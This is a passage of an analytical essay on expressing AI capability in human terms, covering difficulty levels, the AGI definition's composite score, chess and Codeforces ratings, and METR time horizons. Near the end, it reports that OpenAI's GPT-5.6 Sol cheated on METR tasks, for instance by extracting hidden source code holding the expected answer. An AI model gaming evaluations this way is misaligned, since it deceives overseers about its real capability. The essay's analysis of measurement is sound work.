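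These results support the levels as descriptions of difficulty, but not the claim that they form a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Zhou and colleagues explain that claim by saying that doubling the level halves the log odds of success. But on the logistic curves they fit, the log odds fall by the same amount with each level and reach zero where the level equals the model's ability. For a model with an ability of 4, doubling the level from 2 to 4 therefore reduces the log odds from a positive number to zero, not to half.

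Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check whether a level corresponds to a fixed share of humanity. They took questions from school surveys and reasoning tests with known success rates and asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each correctly. Then they calculated the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. By the rule of thumb, the share should fall tenfold with each level on every rubric.

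| Demand | Share of people who succeed falls per level by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Volume (amount of material) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1 |

Raising a question's demand by two levels makes the people who can solve it about a thousand times rarer if the demand is volume, 26 times rarer if it is knowledge, and no rarer if it is comprehension. A model with ability 4 on two rubrics is therefore not equally exceptional on both. Romero and colleagues propose correcting each scale by its own factor, which would solve the problem if the factors were reliable.

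The reliability of the human anchor points depends on the language models' estimates, which nobody can check against a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues ran an easier test, in which they gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the rate of the whole sample. On the ICAR reasoning test, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school survey, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates on TIMSS was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The TIMSS data look most like the world's population, and there the models' adjustment seems to have made the ordering of questions by difficulty worse.

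Marking the scale with population shares doesn't make its steps equal either. IQ scores are also based on population shares, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Unlike an ECI point, though, a population share has a plain meaning.

### Is GPT-5 57% of an AGI?

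Some composites use a human level as their maximum. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as at least matching the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Ten domains contribute up to 10% each, so 100% is AGI. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested model of human cognition. This makes it an exception, because the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored research on human intelligence, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

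| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The totals are added correctly, but they depend on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. GPT-5 scores 97% of the available points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% in the other seven domains. If the three school-like domains made up half of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68%. If they made up 15%, it would score 49%. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give both models a total of zero, because both score zero on long-term memory storage.

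*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between the theory and its use. Psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, so there is less reason to suspect that it was designed to reach a particular verdict. But adapting the tests to machines, weighting the domains and deciding what counts as passing are judgment calls that should be disclosed. The paper praises the definition for naming its reference group precisely, but criticises it for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough. It interprets the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile for AGI, so the 2025 models fail.

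On that reading, "57% of AGI" means 57 points out of 100 on a checklist. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of a well-educated adult's work, since much of that work requires remembering what happened last week. It also doesn't mean that more than half of the progress toward AGI has been made. Ten of the 43 missing points are for memory storage, where there was no gain in the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Strength in another area can't make up for this, because a model that knows far more than any adult still earns at most 10 points for knowledge.

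### Beyond the highest tier

Because of that cap, a system scoring 100% could improve enormously without any change in its total. A composite scale continues past its human tiers, but beyond them the tiers show only that a model is above human level. This is now the case for new models on the Lab's scientific axis, where benchmarks and other models determine how far above the human scores a model is.

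Population levels also have an upper limit. By the rule of thumb, only about one of the eight billion people alive could answer a question at roughly level 11, so higher levels have no human meaning. In practice, the limit comes sooner. Zhou and colleagues already found abilities above 5 for some models in 2025, extrapolating from a small number of level-5 questions. Testing people at level 6 would take a very large sample, since only one person in 100,000 can answer a question at that level.

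The Lab points out that human performance can exceed that of individual experts, and it would like more data on groups. With that data, the scale could add tiers for teams of ten, a hundred or a thousand specialists. Each of these tiers would need a time limit as well as a skill level, because the group of 40 people that reached 35% on FrontierMath in an afternoon would presumably have scored higher after a month.

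## What does a human chess or Codeforces rating say about an AI system?

Chess and competitive programming ratings are based on much better human data than the tiers on a composite scale, most of which depend on two to four scores. Millions of people have these ratings, which come from contests with clear results. An AI system that enters the same contests gets a rating on a scale made for people.

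### What a gap in Elo ratings means

The usual rating system goes back to the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed it for chess. It predicts a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%.

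| Lead in points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Each additional 400 points of Elo difference multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by 10, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of the question, and one Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points.

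The formula can be tested against game results. If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, then A should have odds of 100 to 1 against C. As long as such predictions hold, equal rating gaps mean equal odds everywhere in the pool of players.

As on the ECI, the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary, so ratios of ratings are meaningless. The ratio of two players' values of 10^(R/400) gives the odds between them, but odds of ten to one don't mean that one player is ten times as skilled as the other.

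A gap in points also depends on what counts as a game. Suppose A beats B in 76% of games, with no draws, so the gap is 200 points. A would then win 85% of best-of-three matches, and a rating system that counted whole matches would put the gap between the same two players at 308 points.

### Chess: separate pools

FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against other people. Chess engine lists rate engines, which are programs built only to play chess, on their games against other engines. People and engines rarely meet in rated games, so there is no fixed distance between the two scales. Suppose an engine is rated 3600 on an engine list and a grandmaster is rated 2800 by FIDE. The engine would win, but the 800-point difference doesn't measure how much stronger it is. That difference would imply odds of 100 to 1 only if both ratings came from a shared pool.

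Linking a language model to human ratings requires opponents whose human rating is known. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used the engine Dragon 1, whose makers matched its adjustable skill levels to players on chess.com. Level 1 is rated about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. The paper treats these ratings as fixed and finds the model rating at which the expected total points over all games equal the points the model won. It then adds 35 points because the models always played Black, which is a small disadvantage.

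OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating, about 758. The average chess.com user is rated 611 and the top player 2839. By the Elo formula, o3 would score about 70% of the points against the average user.

The individual results don't fit that number well, though. o3 scored 71.9% against level 5, which has a nominal rating of 750, implying a rating of about 913 for o3. It scored 3.0% against level 10, nominally rated 1375, implying about 771. The overall estimate before the correction for playing Black is about 723, lower than either. So o3 must have scored fewer points against the weakest levels than a player rated 723 would. The nominal ratings of those levels may be too low, or o3 may have lost easy games for reasons unrelated to chess. Kolasani and colleagues include games in which a model timed out.

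### Illegal moves and draws

Chess engines don't make illegal moves and people rarely do, but illegal moves heavily affect language models' results. In *LLM CHESS*, a model loses if it fails three times in a row to give a valid move or command, or if it uses up ten turns without moving. In the first round of tests, against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, these failures ended 72% of games played by models without extended reasoning and 24% of games played by models with it. A rating based on such games measures both chess skill and the ability to follow a protocol.

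Draws cause a different error. GPT-4o won one of its 30 games against the random opponent, lost two and drew 27, for a score of 48%. That score puts it 12 points below the random player under Elo's formula. But a game that reaches 100 moves counts as a draw, so a model that is far ahead but can't deliver checkmate gets the same half point as a model that is close to losing. The random player's rating is −122, but a negative rating is not a problem because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

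The form of the test matters about as much as the model. OpenAI's o4-mini (low) scored 73% against an opponent that played random moves when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves, and 97% when the prompt already contained both. That is a gain of about 400 Elo points without any improvement in the model's understanding of chess, though the figure is rough because each setting had only 30 games.

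All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers don't measure how well the models of late 2026 play. Language models also play one another, for example in Kaggle's Game Arena, which launched in August 2025. Ratings from such a pool can only compare the models with each other unless some of them also play people or a calibrated engine.

### Rating a program that doesn't compete

The website Codeforces runs live programming contests and checks every submitted program against a set of tests. Its ratings resemble Elo ratings, except that one contestant "beats" another by finishing higher in the standings. A 400-point lead therefore means 10 to 1 odds of finishing higher.

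Developers usually estimate a model's rating from past contests. One method works out where the model would have finished in each contest and finds the rating that best explains those places. The other treats each problem as an opponent with the rating Codeforces gives it, because a participant rated 2400 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2400.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) used the method of simulated places to rate models on 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024. All were in or included Division 1, the division for stronger participants. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, and OpenAI also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems. OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human participants. The resulting ratings were 808 for GPT-4o, 1673 for o1 and 2724 for an early version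 of o3.

The method still needs several decisions that have no human equivalent. OpenAI generated 1,162 solutions to each problem, used a learned scoring function to choose the best, and counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed. The paper lists how many of the 1,162 solutions were correct, so readers can calculate the results under other rules.

| Rule | Problems solved, out of 102 |
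|---|---|
| One solution, chosen at random | about 46 |
| Ten solutions, chosen at random | about 62 |
| Ten solutions, chosen by the scoring function | 73 |

On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 solutions were correct, yet the first submission passed. Human participants may also submit more than once, but they can't write a thousand programs and pick the most promising.

The paper shows how selecting among solutions affected the rating of o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. The system was rated 1807 without any special selection, 2092 when it discarded solutions that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and 2214 with the full selection procedure. The same trained model therefore gained 407 points, equivalent to odds of about 10 to 1. A Codeforces rating describes a whole system, including its selection method and computing budget.

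DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early system from 2022, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted ten. It outperformed about 46% of competitors, and its successor, AlphaCode 2, outperformed about 85%.

An AI system's Codeforces rating also depends on how its solving time is counted, because Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions and a computer can work on all the problems at once. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's actual speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating estimate.

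### Percentiles depend on the crowd

Many announcements convert the rating into a percentile, which is easier to understand but requires choosing a comparison group. OpenAI puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while the benchmark paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) places a model rated 804 above 29% of people. The two probably counted different groups of Codeforces users.

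The difference can be much larger. On Codeforces, o1-ioi with its full procedure was at the 98th percentile. OpenAI also entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for the world's best school-age programmers, under the same limits as the contestants. It scored 213 points and placed at the 49th percentile. The Olympiad has a far stronger field, though differences in the problems may also explain some of the gap.

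### Why an independent test gave lower ratings

By the time Zheng and colleagues published their paper, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini-high reportedly had ratings above 2,700 when they could use tools such as a terminal and a search engine. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2116, the highest of the 20 models in their table, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1992 and GPT-4o at 592. The gap between 2116 and 2700 corresponds to odds of nearly 30 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated contestant.

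Part of the explanation is that their models had no tools and one attempt per problem. With a terminal, a model can run its program and correct it. Discarding programs that failed the example tests raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, which suggests how much such testing helps. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' submissions often failed even the example tests.

Extra attempts matter most on the hardest problems. No model in their table solved a problem rated above 3000 on its first attempt. In OpenAI's test, o3 solved 3 of 22 such problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,162 solutions.

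Contamination is a further concern, because solutions and explanations appear online soon after a contest, and a model may have read them in training or may find them with a search engine. Zheng and colleagues collect problems while a contest is running, before any solutions are public. They object that an earlier benchmark built from Codeforces problems relies on archives, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory. OpenAI used contests held after the training cut-off, so contamination probably doesn't explain much of the gap in its case.

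The rating also depends on the kinds of problem in the test. Zheng's team included medallists of programming olympiads, who labelled every problem by topic. Models did well on problems that a known technique or step-by-step reasoning could solve, and badly on those that depended on noticing something unusual. o4-mini-high had a grandmaster's rating on dynamic programming, combinatorics and one type of data structure, but a rating of about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. People's ratings varied much less from topic to topic. OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. One contest can't have changed the result much, but it would have tested a known weakness of such models.

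Even a single model's results can be hard to reconcile with its rating. With a rating of 2724, o3 should solve a problem rated 3400 about 2% of the time and one rated 2000 about 98% of the time, but it solved a 3400 problem and failed a 2000 problem. A few surprises are normal across 102 problems, but the rating formula doesn't account for the variation between topics that Zheng and colleagues measured.

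### The claims of 2026

In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the reasoning mode of the same name. In May, Codeforces listed seven people with higher ratings, led by Benq with 3792. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), Google calculated the rating from a single attempt at each of 222 problems, all with a difficulty above 1500, from contests held from April to October 2025.

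Allowing one attempt is stricter than allowing ten, as OpenAI did. But the contests had ended months earlier, and the document doesn't describe any check for contamination or give the formula that turns solved problems into a rating. The rating is an estimate from old problems, which is weaker evidence than a place in a live contest.

Live results now exist, and several are better than any person's.

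- At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, notes that the hardest problem took nine submissions (Willison (2025) dates the post to 17 September).
- At the 2026 finals of the Japanese site AtCoder, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems in an exhibition match and beat every human finalist, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter that division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).
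- At the 2026 IOI, a specialised version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 points, and the best contestant scored 498.27. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that it had the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants.

The blog halfbuilt also reports that GrandCode, a system of several cooperating AI agents, finished first in three live Codeforces contests in March 2026. These wins would be the most direct evidence for a rating above the best human's, but a short blog summary is weak support for the claim that they happened.

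Ginsburg's results again show how much a strategy can add. On the 2025 IOI problems, special training raised a smaller Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291. A procedure that generates, tests and refines many solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

A single contest win is weaker evidence of ability than a high rating, because a rating also takes the contestant's other results into account. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won an AtCoder contest in which programmers look for good approximate solutions to an optimisation problem. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that it beat 804 people using $1,300 of computing. But the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its estimated rating would place it only 66th among active AtCoder users, according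 to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026).

### Ratings from users' votes

Arenas for language models use the same formula without human players. A user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator treats each vote as a game, so a lead of 400 points means that users prefer the higher-rated model's answers ten times as often as the other's.

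In an arena where people vote on models' answers but write none themselves, the ratings can't place a model above or below human skill. An arena rating of 1500 isn't comparable to a rating of 1500 in chess or on Codeforces. Voters may also reward a longer or friendlier answer as much as a correct one.

The ECI leaves out benchmarks scored with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, in which users compare web applications built by two models. Epoch AI says it excludes them because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. An Elo rating has no upper limit.

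Each rating could easily be converted to the model's expected score against one reference model. With a reference at 1200, a model at 1400 would get 76% and a model at 1000 would get 24%. These scores follow an S-shaped curve like the ECI's. But somebody would have to choose the reference, and stronger models would crowd together near 100%, as they do on old benchmarks. Epoch AI would also have to decide whether users' preferences belong in a measure of capability, which is a harder question than how to format the scores.

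### Above the best human

A rating is well supported where many people have similar ratings. In May 2026, nobody on Codeforces was rated above Benq, at 3792, so the estimate for a stronger system depends on how often it fails to beat much weaker opponents. A system rated 4192 would finish behind Benq in one contest out of 11, and a system rated 4592 in one out of 101. Telling them apart would take at least dozens of contests against Benq. A system that always finishes first has no finite estimate, because its results are always slightly more likely under a higher rating.

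Problem ratings don't remove this limit. A system rated 3455 should solve 99.6% of problems rated 2500, 93% of those rated 3000 and 44% of those rated 3500. The easier problems therefore add little information about its rating, and the estimate depends on the hardest ones. No problem in OpenAI's test contests is rated above 3500. On a test of 20 problems rated 3500, solving 10 would give a rating of 3500, solving 15 would give 3691 and solving 19 would give about 4010. Solving all 20 would give an infinite rating. The ratings of such hard problems are also uncertain, because very few people solve them.

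Chess engines passed the best human players long ago, and the rating scale extends further because engines can play each other. But strong engines rarely lose from the normal starting position. If two engines draw 98 of 100 games and the better one wins the other two, it scores 51% and its rating lead is 7 points. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start many games from positions that favour one side, which produces more decisive results and larger rating gaps. So the size of a gap far above human level depends partly on which openings the organisers choose.

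### Contest ratings and professional programming

OpenAI's paper allows a rough check of whether models with higher contest ratings also do better on ordinary software tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from software projects, and HackerRank Astra (unrelated to the model GPT-6 Astra) has 65 tasks that imitate project work. The table shows how much each OpenAI model improved on its predecessor.

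| Model | Codeforces rating | Gain in rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Gain on HackerRank Astra (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | | | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 1,051 | 22.8 | not reported |

Across successive models from one company, each 100-point rise in rating came with a gain of about 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a surprisingly regular pattern that held at every step from one model to the next. On HackerRank Astra, the gain per 100 rating points was 2.2 percentage points at the first step and 0.7 at the next. The training that improved one skill may also have improved the others, so the pattern doesn't show that raising a contest rating raises the other scores.

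Comparisons between companies look less regular. Zheng and colleagues rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 992, even with maximum reasoning, and o3-mini at 1777, a gap equivalent to odds of about 90 to 1 in o3-mini's favor. Anyone who chose a programming assistant by its Codeforces rating would have ruled out Claude, even though Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a software-engineering benchmark than their overall capability predicts.

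Contest problems are short and self-contained, with a complete specification and an automatic check. Much professional work consists of finding out what a customer needs and changing a large program that other people wrote. A high rating is still informative about a human applicant because employers have met other people with high ratings and know roughly what else they can do, but they have no such experience with a new AI system. Even within contests, what holds for people may not hold for a model. o4-mini-high's rating of 2116 dropped to about 1500 on interactive problems, while a person with the same rating would probably stay close to it.

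## Can human working time serve as the unit?

Contest ratings compare AI systems with people only at contests. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It covers more ordinary work, and its unit is familiar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

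### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking a shell script out of four file names takes people 3 seconds, converting a data file from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

To get these times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no successful attempt to time, a researcher estimates the length.

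A model then tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%. The formula looks like the one behind the ECI, but Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time instead of estimating it from the models' results. Adding new models therefore can't change an old model's horizon, though it can change its ECI.

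The formula is easier to read as odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model's odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β were 0.6 and h were still 2 hours, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

### Is a two-hour horizon twice a one-hour horizon?

Minutes form a ratio scale, so doubling a model's horizon doubles the length of the tasks on which it has an even chance of success. In the formula, the slope β determines how much its odds of success improve. If two models both have a β of 1, the one with double the horizon has double the odds of success on every task. If both have a β of 0.6, its odds are only about 1.5 times as high. If their slopes differ, the ratio of their odds changes with task length, and the model with the longer 50% horizon may have the shorter 80%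 horizon.

Lord's argument applies here too, because a formula could be adjusted to use the logarithm or the square of the horizon and would work just as well. Although human times determine what the number means in terms of tasks, they don't establish a unit of ability.

Charts usually show horizons on a logarithmic axis, which treats every tenfold increase in human time as adding the same difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

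Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these activities took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. A ten-minute task may therefore be little harder than a five-minute one.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, suggests that horizons may add little information beyond a model's average score. This holds exactly if all models share one slope, because the best-fitting horizon then depends only on the weighted share of attempts that succeed. METR gives every model its own slope, but in the tests reported in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a single shared slope predicted unseen results best. With a shared slope, the human times would provide the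 unit but add nothing to the ranking. The unit would still be useful, since "60% of our tasks" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks.

### From ECI points to working time

Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to give their own capability scores a meaning. They took the models that appear in both data sets, apparently about 26, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.85 when checked on the rest:

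horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The horizon doubles with each gain of ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188, of the paper's units. One ECI point is 0.042 of those units, so the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is 5 points per doubling. Over the 40 points between GPT-4 and Gemini 4 Argon, the horizon grows 256-fold at 5 points per doubling and nearly 500-fold at 4.5.

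The measurements can't show which of the two figures is correct. In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 5.3 points per doubling with the old tasks and 4.2 with the new ones. The table compares the line with both sets of horizons, which METR (2026) published when it made the change.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the line | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks |
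|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The line fits the overall rise but not the gap between Claude Opus 4 and o3, which came out within weeks of each other. It predicts that o3's horizon is 2.5 times as long as that of Opus 4, while METR measured a ratio of only 1.1 or 1.2. Capability and horizons have both risen quickly over time, so they would correlate strongly even if they were otherwise unrelated. An R² of 0.85 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially with only about ten models left for the check. The two Claude models also have longer horizons than the line predicts, which fits their strength in agentic work.

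The two measures partly test the same skill, since the ECI includes programming benchmarks and METR's tasks are mostly programming. But a single benchmark usually predicts horizons less well than the combined score does. Ho and colleagues could run the comparison for 18 of their 38 benchmarks, and the median R² was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

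Fithian's finding also implies that the exchange rate should vary, with each doubling worth fewer points up to half an hour and more after that. Five models are too few to show this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the midpoint between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the rate rises from 3.6 to 5.6 points per doubling, but with o3 as the midpoint, it stays at about 4.

Indirect evidence suggests that the link lasted into 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon both rose faster once developers began to release reasoning models. But nobody can test the line directly on today's leading models with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, and the line reaches 16 hours at about 161 ECI points. At Argon's 166 points, the line gives 36 hours, which is longer than any task in the set.

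Ho and colleagues also use the line to convert a capability forecast for 2028 into a horizon in weeks. Such figures depend on how working time is counted. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours.

### Whose time, and on which tasks?

A horizon depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the model. The table converts the effect of each choice into an equivalent difference in ECI, at 4.5 points per doubling of the horizon.

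| Choice | Horizon changes by a factor of | Same effect as |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks instead of old (GPT-5) | 1.55 | 3 ECI points |
| 80% success instead of 50% (models up to early 2025) | 4 to 6 | 9 to 12 points |
| 80% success instead of 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 10 | 15 points |
| Human times from people who know the project | 5 to 18 | 10 to 19 points |
| Visual computer tasks instead of software tasks | 40 to 100 | 24 to 30 points |

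The figures for people who know the project come from a small experiment with real issues in METR's own code. One issue took the code's maintainers 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might need only ten minutes.

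If all human times are off by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time does not change. Errors that mainly affect short tasks distort the doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, human annotators estimated that issues in the shortest category would take about 4 minutes on average, but contractors METR timed on four of them averaged 33 minutes. Underestimating the time for easy tasks makes weak models' horizons too short, so progress looks faster. The doubling time on that benchmark was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

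Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old tasks, meaning a predicted success rate of 50% at that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so factors other than length decide most of these cases. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear feedback and resources that can run out. Among tasks of the same length, success fell by about 8 percentage points for each additional point on their 16-point scale.

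The definition also has to exclude long tasks that are just collections of short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR is interested in long tasks where each step depends on what happened before, such as debugging a complicated system.

A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into less human work either. In a note on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors explains for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. (Naam's complaint about horizons on companies' real tasks is a related one.)

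### When the tasks run out

METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take 8 hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates, and METR finds that about four in five such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, METR expects the longest ones to be partly overestimates, which would make the best models' horizons too long. Kwa and colleagues point out that timing only people who complete a task makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which has the opposite effect.

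No task takes more than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the upper part of a strong model's curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The better results lowered the horizon because they made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR also recalculated the horizon without the 15% of tasks that are public and got 7 hours and 11 minutes. A few machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of the difference.

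The same problem is much worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how evaluators score these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
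|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which would correspond to about 20 ECI points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks, so almost no data remained to show where the curve falls below 50%.

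Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, even though the horizon was meant to help interpret benchmark scores.

METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse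 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks let the scale measure more capable models, but their human completion times are harder to measure. A researcher can time ten people on a one-hour task in an afternoon, but ten attempts at a three-month task would take two and a half years of paid work. METR will have to rely more on estimates, and open-ended work often needs a human judge.

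### An infinite horizon with finite skill

Even a perfect set of long tasks would leave a problem, because people also fail at long tasks. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of lacking some essential knowledge at the start, and then a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake. An AI system has all the knowledge but makes fatal mistakes more often. We can look for the longest task on which the AI succeeds at least as often as the person.

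| AI's chance of getting through a day | Longest task on which it matches the person |
|---|---|
| 98% | 5 days |
| 98.5% | 10 days |
| 98.75% | 20 days |
| 98.875% | 41 days |
| 99% | no limit |

Each doubling takes half as much improvement as the one before. At 99%, the AI makes daily mistakes exactly as often as the person and still has its advantage in knowledge, so it does not fall behind at any task length. Both still fail most tasks that last several months, so the AI is not infinitely skilled.

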